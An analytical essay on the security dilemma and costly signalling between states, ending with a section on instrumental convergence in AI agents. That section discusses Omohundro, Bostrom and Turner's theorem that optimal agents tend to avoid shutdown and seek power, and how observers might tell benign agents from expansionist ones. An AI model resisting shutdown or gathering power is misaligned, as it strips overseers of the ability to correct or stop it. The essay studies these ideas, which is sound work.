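Long before anyone tested the model, sceptics doubted that usable signals exist. Montgomery (2006) argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that to show its motives, a security-seeker must often do something that leaves it more vulnerable to an aggressor. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, went further and denied that either a state's behaviour or its domestic character reliably reveals its intentions. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, is similarly pessimistic. Yoder and Haynes describe a "Goldilocks problem" in which a convincing signal is too dangerous even for a security-seeker to send when states feel insecure, but expansionists can send it too when states feel secure.

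Jervis thought security-seekers were best off when defence is easier than attack and others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Montgomery's argument implies that these are not the conditions in which security-seekers are easiest to recognise. Greedy states will choose defensive weapons too, because these give more for the money, so that choice reveals little. A state that wants to prove its motive must then make a much larger concession. Montgomery concluded that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when the two kinds of weapon are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

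Yoder and Haynes reply that Kydd's model logically rules out the Goldilocks problem, because the right stakes always exist. Since a rational state that receives a credible signal cannot go on assuming the worst, they conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states. That seems too strong. An offensive realist could grant that suitable stakes always exist and point out that at 5% trust they range only from 0.10 to 0.11. Very distrustful states could still seldom learn each other's motives, even if it is false that states never can.

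Yoder has since become more cautious. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that models of reassurance rely on assumptions that make credible signals look easier to send than they are. He compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to convince a rival that it is willing to fight. A leader who really means to fight loses nothing by making a public threat, because she will never have to back down and face her voters' contempt. Peaceful leaders can rarely signal their intentions without such a loss. If they cut their army or give up a strategic position, they become less safe whatever their intentions, and the danger may come from a third country outside the exchange.

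The two-round game leaves out third countries, but they are simple to add. Suppose that cooperating in the first round lowers the payoff of both types by a fixed amount because it exposes them to other enemies. At 10% trust, the prize is worth only 0.2. If the loss from exposure is larger than that, a security-seeker will not cooperate at any stakes, and the range disappears. A country with several enemies may therefore be unable to reassure any of them, even if it wants peace with all of them.

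Yoder also questions whether the two rounds test the same thing. Kydd's example of a trade treaty followed by a security treaty relies on the assumption that a state has one motive for both. But a state might prefer mutual cooperation on trade and still want its neighbour's territory. It would then cooperate sincerely on trade, and the neighbour would learn nothing about its territorial aims. Governments exploit this ambiguity. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany told the Allies that it was acting to reunite ethnic Germans, which implied that its aims would end there.

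### Rising powers

A state that expects to grow stronger has a special reason to wait, because it can gain far more later than it can now. In the two-round game, this means its α is small. An expansionist in this position will cooperate while it is weak. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. It had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing order, but some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have behaved well then, to let its economy grow without provoking containment.

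In several models, the other side can make such cooperation more informative. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* considers a declining state that adopts limited containment short of war. The rising state will then face some opposition even if it cooperates, so an expansionist has less to gain from pretending.

The two-round game can illustrate this, although Yoder's own model is more elaborate. Suppose that trust is one third and α is 0.5. An expansionist must give up 0.5 to win a prize worth 0.67, so it imitates the security-seeker. If containment halves the prize to 0.33, imitation is no longer worthwhile. A security-seeker gives up only 0.17, so it still cooperates, and its cooperation is now credible. But containment is itself ambiguous, and a peaceful rising state may take it as a sign of hostility. If its trust falls far enough, it will stop cooperating too.

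A declining state can also withdraw from a region, which Yoder says removes the constraints that make a hostile riser behave well. An expansionist then has more to gain by acting at once. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, a 2025 conference paper, argue that the possibility of limited conflict can help as well. In their model of shifting power, low-level conflict can make assurances credible and so prevent a larger conflict, though policymakers often regard it as destabilising.

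Haynes and Yoder, in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, identify a different situation in which states have reason to act honestly. Everyone knows that disarming is cooperative, so an expansionist knows what to imitate. On some issues, though, whether an act counts as cooperative depends on what the other side wants. Suppose a state does not know whether its rival would like a regional organisation to be strong or weak. If it misrepresents its own preference to please the rival, it may guess wrong, so it has more reason to follow its real preference. Mutual uncertainty thus makes both sides easier to read. Yoder and Haynes (2020) observed in *Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance* that, if this is correct, states could readily overcome misplaced suspicion under a range of realistic conditions, and they tested the theory in the laboratory. It offers little help with tanks and missiles, however,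 because each state already knows that its rival would prefer it to have fewer.

Another approach is to find acts that a rival can hardly exploit. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises an argument by Roseanne McManus and her coauthors that domestic policies are often more useful than arms reductions, because they can indicate a government's international intentions without exposing the country to an untrustworthy rival. The two-round game shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the first-round loss from cooperating against a defector falls to a tenth of its earlier size for both types. At 10% trust, a security-seeker then expects to gain slightly from cooperating, however high the stakes. An expansionist that imitated it would still give up the chance to exploit cooperators, so it refuses to do so once α is above about 1.05. The types therefore separate at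 every α above that level, rather than only between 0.20 and 0.25.

But this works only if an expansionist would lose something by the act. In the game, the expansionist gives up the chance to exploit a cooperator. A government that wanted to conquer its neighbour might be happy to reform its courts or land tenure, and in that case the reform would not show which type it was.

### An experiment with 321 subjects

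Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's two-round game at Purdue University with 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations. In each game, the computer paired two subjects at random and made each one a security-seeker or an expansionist. The probability of being a security-seeker was one third, one half or two thirds. Subjects knew their own type and this probability, which served as their initial trust. The first-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the second round.

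The experiment paid subjects according to the payoffs in the tables. In the second round, a payoff of −1 earned nothing, and each additional point earned about 33 cents, up to $1 for a payoff of 2. Between the rounds, subjects guessed their opponent's type, earning $0.50 if they were right, and said how confident they were, so the experiment recorded their beliefs as well as their actions.

The settings favoured cooperation. The model predicted that security-seekers would cooperate in the first round under 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and that pairs of security-seekers would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of them. Yoder and Haynes chose these settings because they reasoned that a theory that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. In preliminary trials where trust was always one third, they had also found much less cooperation than the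 model predicted.

Costlier signals were indeed more informative. Security-seekers sent under 60% of all cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, half of all players were security-seekers, so a cooperative act at the lowest stakes was only weak evidence that a player was one. At the highest stakes, the odds that a cooperator was a security-seeker were between five and six to one. Subjects seem to have understood this, because their trust rose more after a costly signal than after a less costly one.

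Both types cooperated less as the stakes (α) rose, but expansionists' cooperation fell sooner. It dropped sharply as α went from 0.2 to 0.4, while security-seekers cooperated at a fairly steady rate up to 0.6. Pairs of security-seekers therefore cooperated most often in the second round at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model predicts.

Expansionists also revealed their type when, in theory, they should have hidden it. In the model, at a trust of two thirds, both types cooperate in the first round at every α up to 1, so an observer learns nothing. In the laboratory, cooperation was still informative under those conditions. Real people with a motive to deceive may do so less consistently than the theory assumes, at least when the sums are small and the victim is a stranger they will soon leave.

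However, reassurance succeeded much less often than the model predicted. Across all levels of trust, pairs of security-seekers cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at α = 0.6, the best value. Even at a trust of two thirds, the best rate was 54%. At a trust of one third, such pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes. The model predicts no failures at α = 0.8 and α = 1, which fall in its separating range.

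Yoder and Haynes read the low-trust results as evidence against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust does not matter. They acknowledge that his model implies a narrower range at lower trust, so some decline is to be expected. A trust of one third is not very low. The separating range there runs from 0.67 to 2, so its upper end is three times its lower end. The experiment did not include a trust of 10% or 5%, where the range is very narrow and where offensive realists would place most serious rivals. If students often fail to reassure each other at 33%, they seem unlikely to do better at 5%.

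### Why did security-seekers defect?

Security-seekers defected in the first round 43.4% of the time when cooperating was the rational choice given other subjects' actual behavior. At a trust of two thirds and an α of 0.6, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting.

Yoder and Haynes think many of these subjects were irrationally pessimistic, much as offensive realists say states must be. When an opponent cooperated, security-seekers who had cooperated themselves raised their trust by an average of 0.254, while those who had defected raised theirs by 0.189. The defectors also guessed their opponent's type correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators.

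The gap in accuracy is substantial, but the gap in trust is only about 6.5 percentage points, which seems too small to explain on its own why so many people refused to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes allow that risk aversion may have contributed. Some subjects may also have expected everyone else to defect, which would make defecting sensible. Yoder and Haynes note that this expectation cannot explain why defectors drew weaker conclusions from cooperation they had already seen. It could still explain some of the defections.

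If security-seekers often defect when a confident security-seeker would cooperate, then whatever the cause, defection is weaker evidence of expansionism than the model implies. In the model's separating equilibrium, only expansionists defect. An observer who assumed this in the laboratory would have mistaken a great many security-seekers for expansionists.

Subjects did not change their behaviour much over a session, so unfamiliarity with the rules is probably not the explanation. They also differed from one another. Many took the risk of cooperating, and more often under the conditions in which, according to the model, they should. Yoder and Haynes therefore treat worst-case thinking as a trait of some individuals, but how common it is among people who run governments remains an open question.

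### From students to governments

Using students as subjects affects some findings more than others. The students came from a well-regarded economics programme and had probably met such games before, but they had no experience of making foreign policy. Yoder and Haynes argue that if leaders are more rational than students, leaders should follow the model more closely. Intermediate stakes would then still work best for leaders, but the shortfall in cooperation might shrink. Yoder and Haynes also cite research in which military officers and students made different choices and gathered different amounts of information, though they doubt that it applies to a game this abstract.

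The experiment's design matters at least as much as its sample. Yoder and Haynes built the structure of Kydd's model into the experiment, so it can show whether people in that situation behave as the model predicts, but not whether governments are ever in it. The subjects knew the probability that an opponent was an expansionist and the exact value of α. A government has to guess both, which should make reassurance harder outside the laboratory. But governments can also talk, study each other for decades and choose their own concessions, none of which the students could do. A subject whose trust was misplaced lost 33 cents in the second round, so the results are weak evidence of how someone who fears losing a country would behave.

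Yoder and Haynes mention Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun's *Price of Peace*, a survey experiment on psychological bias in reassurance. Yoder's 2026 article cites other experiments on whether the public would punish a leader for breaking her word. The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint was weaker than the penalty for failing to carry out a threat, and some studies found no penalty at all. Peaceful leaders therefore cannot rely on their voters to make their promises credible, particularly if those voters are hawks who would welcome a broken promise.

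Policymakers may also care about a different kind of cost from the one in Kydd's model. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how leaders judge an adversary's reassurances, argues that cost alone cannot explain why they believe some signals and not others. It argues that they look for signs that the adversary's leaders are risking their own political position, for example by giving up some control over domestic politics. A troop cut that was costly for the country but politically safe for its ruler might therefore not persuade them.

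All these models and experiments treat each side's motive as fixed while the other side tries to discover it. Yoder and Haynes's *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) instead lets cooperation change what the other side wants. A security-seeker then has more reason to take the first risk, and may even keep cooperating with a state that has not reciprocated, in the hope of changing it. Two security-seekers can still come into conflict. Continued cooperation also becomes harder to interpret, because the cooperating state might have been a security-seeker from the start or might have become one along the way.

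## Which behaviours separate the two types, and which do not?

Governments seldom see a rival send a costly signal of the right size, so they mostly watch ordinary conduct, such as budgets, railways, treaties and border claims. Some of this conduct is much better evidence than the rest. A state's actions can reveal a good deal about its motive once its fear has gone or someone has offered a remedy for it, but they reveal little while it is still afraid.

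### Arming

The kind of weapons a state buys is a weaker guide to its type than one might expect. Observers often look at it because both types arm under threat, but *The Security Dilemma Revisited* lists four reasons why a pure security-seeker might buy offensive weapons: attack may be much easier than defence, the state may have distant allies to protect, it may need to retake ground lost early in a war, and the threat of a counterattack may deter. France had the second reason after the First World War. It had promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe and, as Jervis pointed out, could do so only by attacking Germany. Having the means to attack, however, endangered Germany whatever the French intended.

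A more useful question is whether a buildup exceeds what safety requires. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether arming is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. He had argued in 1992 that an adversary is more likely to infer hostile aims from offensive forces a state doesn't need than from those it does. But he allowed that a government might buy unneeded weapons without hostile aims, perhaps as a bargaining chip in arms control or for domestic political reasons.

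The two sides may also disagree about what is excessive. As China's conventional forces grew, the Obama administration moved more American forces to East Asia. Glaser writes that China thought the United States already had enough forces there for its stated purposes and took the move as a hostile act.

An observer who treated having more arms than security requires as proof of greed would have had to call both Cold War superpowers expansionists. Such excess should be easier to recognise where security is cheap, and Jervis estimated in 1978 that deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than 1% of its national product. Either superpower could offset the other's expensive attempt to gain a disarming first strike by spending much less on protecting its own missiles, so neither had a purely military reason to match every increase by the other. Both still chose to put several warheads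 on each missile, and Glaser thinks both would have been safer if neither had.

### Buffers and cheap resources

Taking land on its borders does little to show whether a state is frightened or greedy. Both types may want that land, and an expansionist can start with the provinces that a frightened state would want most. Taking resources that are easy to acquire is even weaker evidence, because the easier they are to get, the less fear it takes to make them worth having.

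What a state does with a buffer is better evidence. A defender, unlike an attacker, wants a buffer to be hard to cross. Balfour valued Afghanistan's "non-conducting" qualities, meaning that it had no railways and few roads, so Russia could not use its superior numbers there. When Britain and Russia later divided Persia into spheres of influence, Russia asked for assurances that Britain would not build threatening railways in the British sphere. Russia had also chosen a broader railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder to supply an attack in either direction.

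But railways also carry trade and reinforcements, so building one does not show whether a state is fearful or expansionist. In a British army memorandum of 1903, W. G. Nicholson wrote that a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, would give Britain a "considerable defensive advantage" if only Britain built one, and Russia a "considerable offensive advantage" if only Russia did. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither would build one.

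### Striking first

Both types preempt when they think an attack is likely enough. Even Bismarck, who once likened preventive war to committing suicide from fear of death, said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the time.

A first strike is stronger evidence of expansionism when the attacker could have waited safely, such as behind good fortifications. An expansionist can hide its motive by provoking its victim into mobilising and then citing the mobilisation as its reason for attacking. A security-seeker can look like an expansionist if it strikes at a danger that never existed. A successful first strike also destroys much of the evidence, since nobody can then observe whether the other side would have attacked.

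### Professing defensive aims

Expansionists can profess peaceful aims as easily as security-seekers can. Security-seekers often overestimate how convincing their own assurances are. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, Soviet fear of the treaty would have been evidence of Soviet guilt.

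The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) discusses a more recent video in which NATO again describes itself as purely defensive. It accepts that this may be true, but argues that Russia was unlikely to take the claim at face value and might have valid reasons to feel threatened.

A statement of aims is more useful if it is specific. A government that says it wants a province only to keep an enemy's army out implies that it would accept another way of keeping the army out, which other states can then offer.

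### Accepting a guarantee in place of a gain

In the stag hunt used earlier, a security-seeker defects if it thinks the other side will cooperate with a probability of only 0.3, because its threshold for cooperating is 0.5. Its average payoff would be −0.1 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting. An expansionist in the same position also defects.

Suppose a third party insures anyone who cooperates and is then exploited, so the loss is 0.25 instead of 1. The threshold falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. The security-seeker's average payoff from cooperating rises to 0.425, which is more than the 0.3 it gets from defecting, so it cooperates. The expansionist averages 0.125 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, so it still defects. The guarantee makes their conduct differ, even though their motives and their estimates of the other side have not changed.

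The insurance must cover only the loss from having cooperated. If the third party compensated the state for any conflict, whether or not it had cooperated, the payoff from mutual defection would rise as well. With 0.75 added to both outcomes, the threshold is still 0.5 and the security-seeker still defects. Jervis made a similar point about vulnerability. He thought it best for a state to lose little if others cheat it but a lot in the long run if cooperation collapses. A state that is safe whatever happens can use that safety to exploit others.

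The test also fails if the guarantee is too generous. If the third party's compensation left an exploited cooperator with more than about 0.43, the expansionist would cooperate too, and the observer could no longer tell the two types apart by whether they cooperate.

The worst problem is that the security-seeker may not believe the guarantee. If it sees only an even chance that the guarantor will pay, its expected loss from exploitation is 0.625, its threshold is about 38%, and it defects. To cooperate, it must be at least 76% sure that the guarantor will pay. A very pessimistic security-seeker may refuse even a guarantee it fully believes, because if it expects cooperation with a probability of only 10%, it is still below the threshold of 20%. Refusing a guarantee is therefore much weaker evidence than accepting one.

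A guarantor is sometimes believed because it has changed something visible or has its own interest in keeping its promise. In the 1970s, Ethiopia asked for guarantees that the neighbouring Territory of Afars and Issas would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the Territory replied that the railway linking them was already the best possible guarantee, because the Territory could not do without the revenue.

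Jervis described a civilian version of the guarantee test. White residents of Rhodesia feared a mass exodus in which those who left last would get the least for their property. A proposed "safety net" would have guaranteed fair payment to anyone who left. Jervis argued that this would make people more likely to stay, since they would not need to leave before everyone else. Those who wanted to leave anyway would presumably still have gone, so the guarantee would have distinguished them from people who were planning to leave only out of fear.

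The naval agreements of the 1920s came close to a guarantee test between states. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its navy to three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan gave up the means of beating the American fleet far from home, and in return an American attack on Japan became much harder. Each side could see whether the other was building battleships or fortifications, so neither had to rely on promises alone.

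Japan passed this test, yet by 1941 it was trying to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. It might have been an expansionist in 1922, imitating a security-seeker because it had more to gain later. But it seems at least as likely that power shifted inside Japan. When civilian leaders accepted a seven-to-ten ratio for lighter warships in 1930, the admirals objected strongly. The treaties showed what the government of the day would accept but were poor evidence about the men who might replace it.

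### Slowing down when the threat falls

A security-seeker should arm less when it has less to fear. Germany between the wars is Jervis's clearest case of a state that did not do this. Britain and France expected defence to dominate any future war and kept relaxed, unthreatening forces. A Germany content with the status quo could have felt secure behind its own fortifications. Germany instead spent money and attention on ways to break through a defensive stalemate.

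Even this evidence did not persuade people who had already made up their minds. The British thought the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, so they were inclined to believe Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances.

An expansionist can slow down for a while, particularly if it is short of money. Some expansionists would slow down without pretending. In the resource contest described earlier, the mildly greedy actor would cut back exactly as much as the pure security-seeker if their rival weakened. It values resources, but not enough to justify what it must give up to get them unless it is also threatened. Slowing down therefore rules out only an actor that finds gains worth pursuing even when it is safe.

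Security-seekers, like expansionists, may keep military spending high after a threat recedes. A government may have several enemies, only one of which has become less dangerous. As First Lord of the Admiralty, Winston Churchill worried that even small countries buying large warships might one day join a coalition against Britain. He wrote, "It is sport to them. It is death to us." Arms manufacturers and military services may also keep spending high after the reason for it has gone. Before drawing a conclusion from a rival's budget, an observer should give the rival time to notice that it is safer and check where its remaining forces are pointed.

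### Passing up a safe gain

If a state could take something valuable at no risk, but having it would make the state no safer, an expansionist has a reason to take it and a security-seeker does not. This test follows from the definitions, but suitable opportunities are rare.

A government that defines security broadly enough will see nearly every gain as adding to it. A French spokesman said in 1930 that security included the world's respect for a people and everything else that made up "the grandeur, the life itself, of the nation". A minister of Catherine the Great said that whatever stops growing begins to rot. Someone who sincerely believes this will fail the test out of fear, and it may then be unclear how much the distinction between fear and greed still matters.

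The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a gain. China considers Taiwan part of its homeland, and according to Glaser its officials regard the possible use of force there as a matter of security, not greedy expansion. The United States opposes settling the question by force. If China held back, Americans might think it had passed up a gain, while the Chinese government would think it had tolerated a loss.

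Declining to take a territory says little about a state's motives if an expansionist would not have wanted it either. Jervis noted that a state might not want a territory that lacks raw materials, is expensive to garrison, or has a population that would be hard to absorb. Small sacrifices also prove little, because an expansionist can make them while waiting for something better. Restraint separates the two types only when an expansionist in the same position would be very unlikely to refuse the prize.

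### Returning gains once protected

A state that took land only for safety should be willing to return it once the state is safe by other means. This is the most demanding test, because the state gives up something it already holds and may not be able to recover. An expansionist would usually lose more by returning land to imitate a security-seeker than by postponing a conquest.

For that reason, frightened security-seekers will often fail. They have to believe the new protection will outlast the need for it. Other states may also take a great power's retreat for weakness. Jervis noted that a withdrawal that would seem normal for a small power can invite attack when a great power makes it.

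For a withdrawal to separate the two types, the territory must also have been worth keeping. After the United States conquered the Philippines, it could not protect them without denying Japan the ability to defend its home islands. Some American officials, including military officers, thought the best solution was to abandon them. Even an expansionist might have been glad to do so, because the islands were a military liability.

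### The insecure greedy state

Glaser's insecure greedy state, which has both motives, can pass one test and fail another without any pretence.

A state might claim a mountain pass from its neighbour because it fears an enemy could invade through it, and also claim a rich port of no military value out of greed. If other states offered a convincing guarantee against invasion, the state would drop its claim to the pass but keep its claim to the port. An observer who watched only the pass would call the state a security-seeker, while one who watched only the port would call it an expansionist.

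| Behaviour | Security-seeker | Expansionist | Insecure greedy state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms when threatened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes buffers and cheap resources when threatened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strikes first when attack looks likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Professes defensive aims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts a believed guarantee in place of a gain | Yes | No | Only for gains it wanted for safety |
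| Slows down when the threat falls | Yes | Only if gains are not worth their cost | Partly |
| Passes up a safe gain that adds no security | Yes | No | No |
| Returns gains once protected | Yes | No | Returns buffers, keeps prizes |

The table assumes that nobody is imitating another type and that security-seekers recognise when they are safe. Neither is certain, so observers have to think in probabilities. Suppose that pure security-seekers, expansionists and insecure greedy states are equally common. When a threat falls, 80% of the security-seekers slow down, 20% of the expansionists and 60% of the mixed states. Offered a safe gain that adds no security, 10%, 90% and 80% take it. These percentages are invented, but they show why one test is not enough. If a state slows down, the best guess is that it is a security-seeker, at 50%, with a mixed state at 38%. If it then also takes the safe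 gain, the probability that it is mixed rises to 65%, and the probability that it is a security-seeker falls to 11%. (This treats the two acts as independent once the type is given.)

Greed and insecurity can also reinforce each other. Glaser observed that a state that judges its own position poorly may justify greedy policies as necessary for its safety and come to believe the justification. If those policies provoke other countries to ally against it, it may take the alliance as proof that it was in danger all along. Its fear is by then genuine, and a guarantee could relieve it but would not remove the ambitions that started the process.

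Glaser suggests in a 2024 article that Russia may be such a state. In his account, Russia had designs on Ukraine well before NATO moved toward admitting the country, and NATO's expansion then made Russia insecure and more likely to act on those designs. Glaser concludes that if NATO had given up on expanding, the invasion might have been delayed but would still have happened. If he is right, an observer who saw Russia hold back for some years after such a concession could easily have concluded that fear was its only motive.

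### Germany in 1914

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders deliberately brought on the First World War to make their country a world power. He relied heavily on government archives. His best-known document, a September 1914 programme from the office of Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, proposed annexations and an economic bloc under German leadership. Critics have pointed out that the war was more than a month old by then, so the programme is weaker evidence of why Germany entered it.

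Other historians stress Germany's fear of Russia, which was enlarging its army and building railways toward the German frontier, and expected to finish around 1917. German generals thought they could win a war in 1914 but might lose one a few years later. In this account, Germany fought a *preventive* war, which a state begins because it expects its enemy to be stronger later, whether or not that enemy is about to attack.

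Jervis called the choice between these readings misleading "to some extent". German leaders believed that the attacker had the advantage, so war seemed the best way both to expand and to avoid a drastic loss of influence. They saw no way to merely keep what Germany had. If that is right, greedy leaders and frightened ones would have done much the same in July 1914. But they would have responded differently if Germany had been safe, so the question of which kind they were still has an answer.

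The Schlieffen Plan does not settle whether Germany was a fearful security-seeker or an expansionist. It called for a quick victory over France before the army turned on Russia. Jervis thought that even a Germany content with the status quo would almost have been forced into a plan like this, since it could not hold off both enemies at once. Glaser considered a defensive strategy possible if Germany wanted only to protect its borders. He cited the political scientist Jack Snyder, who argued that the best option might have included a limited offensive in the east. If such a strategy was available, choosing the Schlieffen Plan is evidence of expansionist aims if German leaders knew about the alternative, and of bad military analysis if they did not. Snyder and Stephen Van Evera blame poor evaluation for much of Germany's conduct, while Scott Sagan has argued that there were sound reasons for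 its strategy.

A believable guarantee would have been a much better test. Russia could have offered to halt its military programme and western railway construction for ten years, under inspection, if Germany restrained Austria-Hungary. A Germany driven by fear of Russian growth would have had good reason to accept, but nobody made such an offer. Grey did propose a four-power conference late in July, which Germany declined. Since a conference on the Balkan crisis would not have limited Russia's growth, Germany might have declined it just as readily whether it was driven by fear or by greed.

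The threat from Russia eventually fell after the revolutions of 1917, when Russia could no longer fight. In the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk of March 1918, Germany made it give up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces. This is probably the strongest evidence of expansionism in Germany's conduct. However, Germany was still at war in the west and short of food, so Ukrainian grain was valuable for its survival. The army's leaders also had far more power over policy than in 1914. The treaty is therefore fairly convincing evidence that those leaders wanted more than safety, but much weaker evidence of what Bethmann Hollweg wanted in 1914.

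German ambitions far from Russia would also be hard to explain by fear of Russia. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, describes Imperial Germany as seeking world power in the Western Hemisphere at the expense of the United States, but postponing these ambitions because of crises closer to home. To outside observers, postponing a gain would have looked the same as passing it up, so telling the two apart requires evidence of what German leaders were planning.

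Historians still disagree about whether imperial Germany was a fearful security-seeker or an expansionist. Xu (2016), in *Security Dilemma, Strategic Imbalance and Imperial Germany's Fragile Rise*, called the lessons of its rise highly controversial almost a hundred years on. Germany seems to fit the insecure greedy state better than either pure type. It had powerful neighbours on both sides, which any government in Berlin would have had to fear, but Jervis thought it made its position worse by behaving arrogantly and erratically and by wanting an unreasonable degree of security. We cannot tell from Germany's conduct in July 1914 how much of it came from each motive, because both favoured war.

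## Does instrumental convergence make benign and expansionist AI agents behave alike?

An AI agent might gather resources and resist shutdown because doing so helps with its task, not out of fear or greed. Its *final goal*, meaning what it wants for its own sake, might be to prove theorems or deliver groceries. Such an agent is *benign* if it can achieve its final goals without anyone else having to lose. An expansionist agent has control over others, or gains at their expense, as a final goal. A benign agent may care about its own safety only as a means, but like a security-seeking state, it would give up expansion if it could achieve its goals without expanding.

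*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as survival and resources. The arguments for it give some reason to expect benign and expansionist agents to want the same means, but much less reason to expect them to use the same methods or stop at the same point.

### The argument from useful means

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm unless people design them carefully. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", such as a drive to improve themselves, which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the possible harm as a side effect of pursuing a harmless goal.

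Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, combined this idea with his *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent agent might want nothing except to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom thought people could still predict some of what it would want as a means to its goal. He listed survival, keeping its final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, still wants digits and has more computers.

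Bostrom expected agents to pursue the convergent means, but wrote that "the specific actions" they would take were not predictable. He also warned that the presence of other powerful agents complicated the argument in ways nobody yet fully understood.

### Turner's theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of part of the thesis. They model an agent's world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *reward function* assigns a number, the reward, to each state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less.

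In a simple example, an agent can take one action that leads to a single end state, A, or another that leads to a choice between two end states, B and C. Only the rewards of the end states matter, and the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is therefore equally likely to have the highest reward. The second action is optimal whenever B or C has the highest reward, which is the case for two thirds of reward functions. If the second action led to a choice of 99 end states instead of two, it would be optimal for 99% of them.

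The theorem does not need a random draw. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and in four of these B or C gets the highest reward. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. An action tends to be optimal if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. They proved that this is true of an action when the options after it include a relabelled copy of the options after the alternative, under conditions that keep the two sets of options apart.

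They also define the power that an agent has in a state s:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can earn from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The average covers many possible reward functions, so power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

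An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown under most reward functions, because shutdown leaves only one possible future. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but varying the rewards. Under most reward functions, the player should avoid being killed by a ghost, although few of those functions resemble the game's real scoring system.

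The theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually hide some information and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result beyond optimal policies to many decision procedures that someone could redirect toward different outcomes by changing a parameter. The 2019 paper's further claim, that agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, is a conjecture.

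The theorem's main limitation for an observer is that it does not compare benign agents with expansionists. Suppose that A in the example means letting operators switch the agent off, B means staying on to do harmless work, and C means staying on to take control. If each is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, one third of agents are expansionists. All of the expansionists take the second action, but only half of the benign agents do. An observer who sees an agent take that action should therefore raise the probability that the agent is an expansionist from one third to one half.

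If every benign agent preferred B to A, an agent's first move would not show whether it was benign or expansionist. Its next move would, because a benign agent would go to B and an expansionist to C. The example therefore shows both why agents might share an instrumental goal and how their conduct can differ once they have achieved it.

### Random goals and trained ones

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He asks what it would be rational for such an agent to do, which he separates from what would be useful for it to have. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values the money less than the time it would take. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard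 resources first, since that would delay the milk.

Gallow found that an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He found no similar bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. To illustrate the first bias, suppose an agent can choose B, C or a coin toss between them. The toss is never better than the agent's favourite of the two, so it is almost never the best choice.

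Trying to gain power may give an agent more choices later, but it usually leaves more to chance, so the two biases work against each other. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a decision a reader had proposed. If benign agents seek power less often than the convergence thesis implies, observers can learn more about an agent from seeing it seek power.

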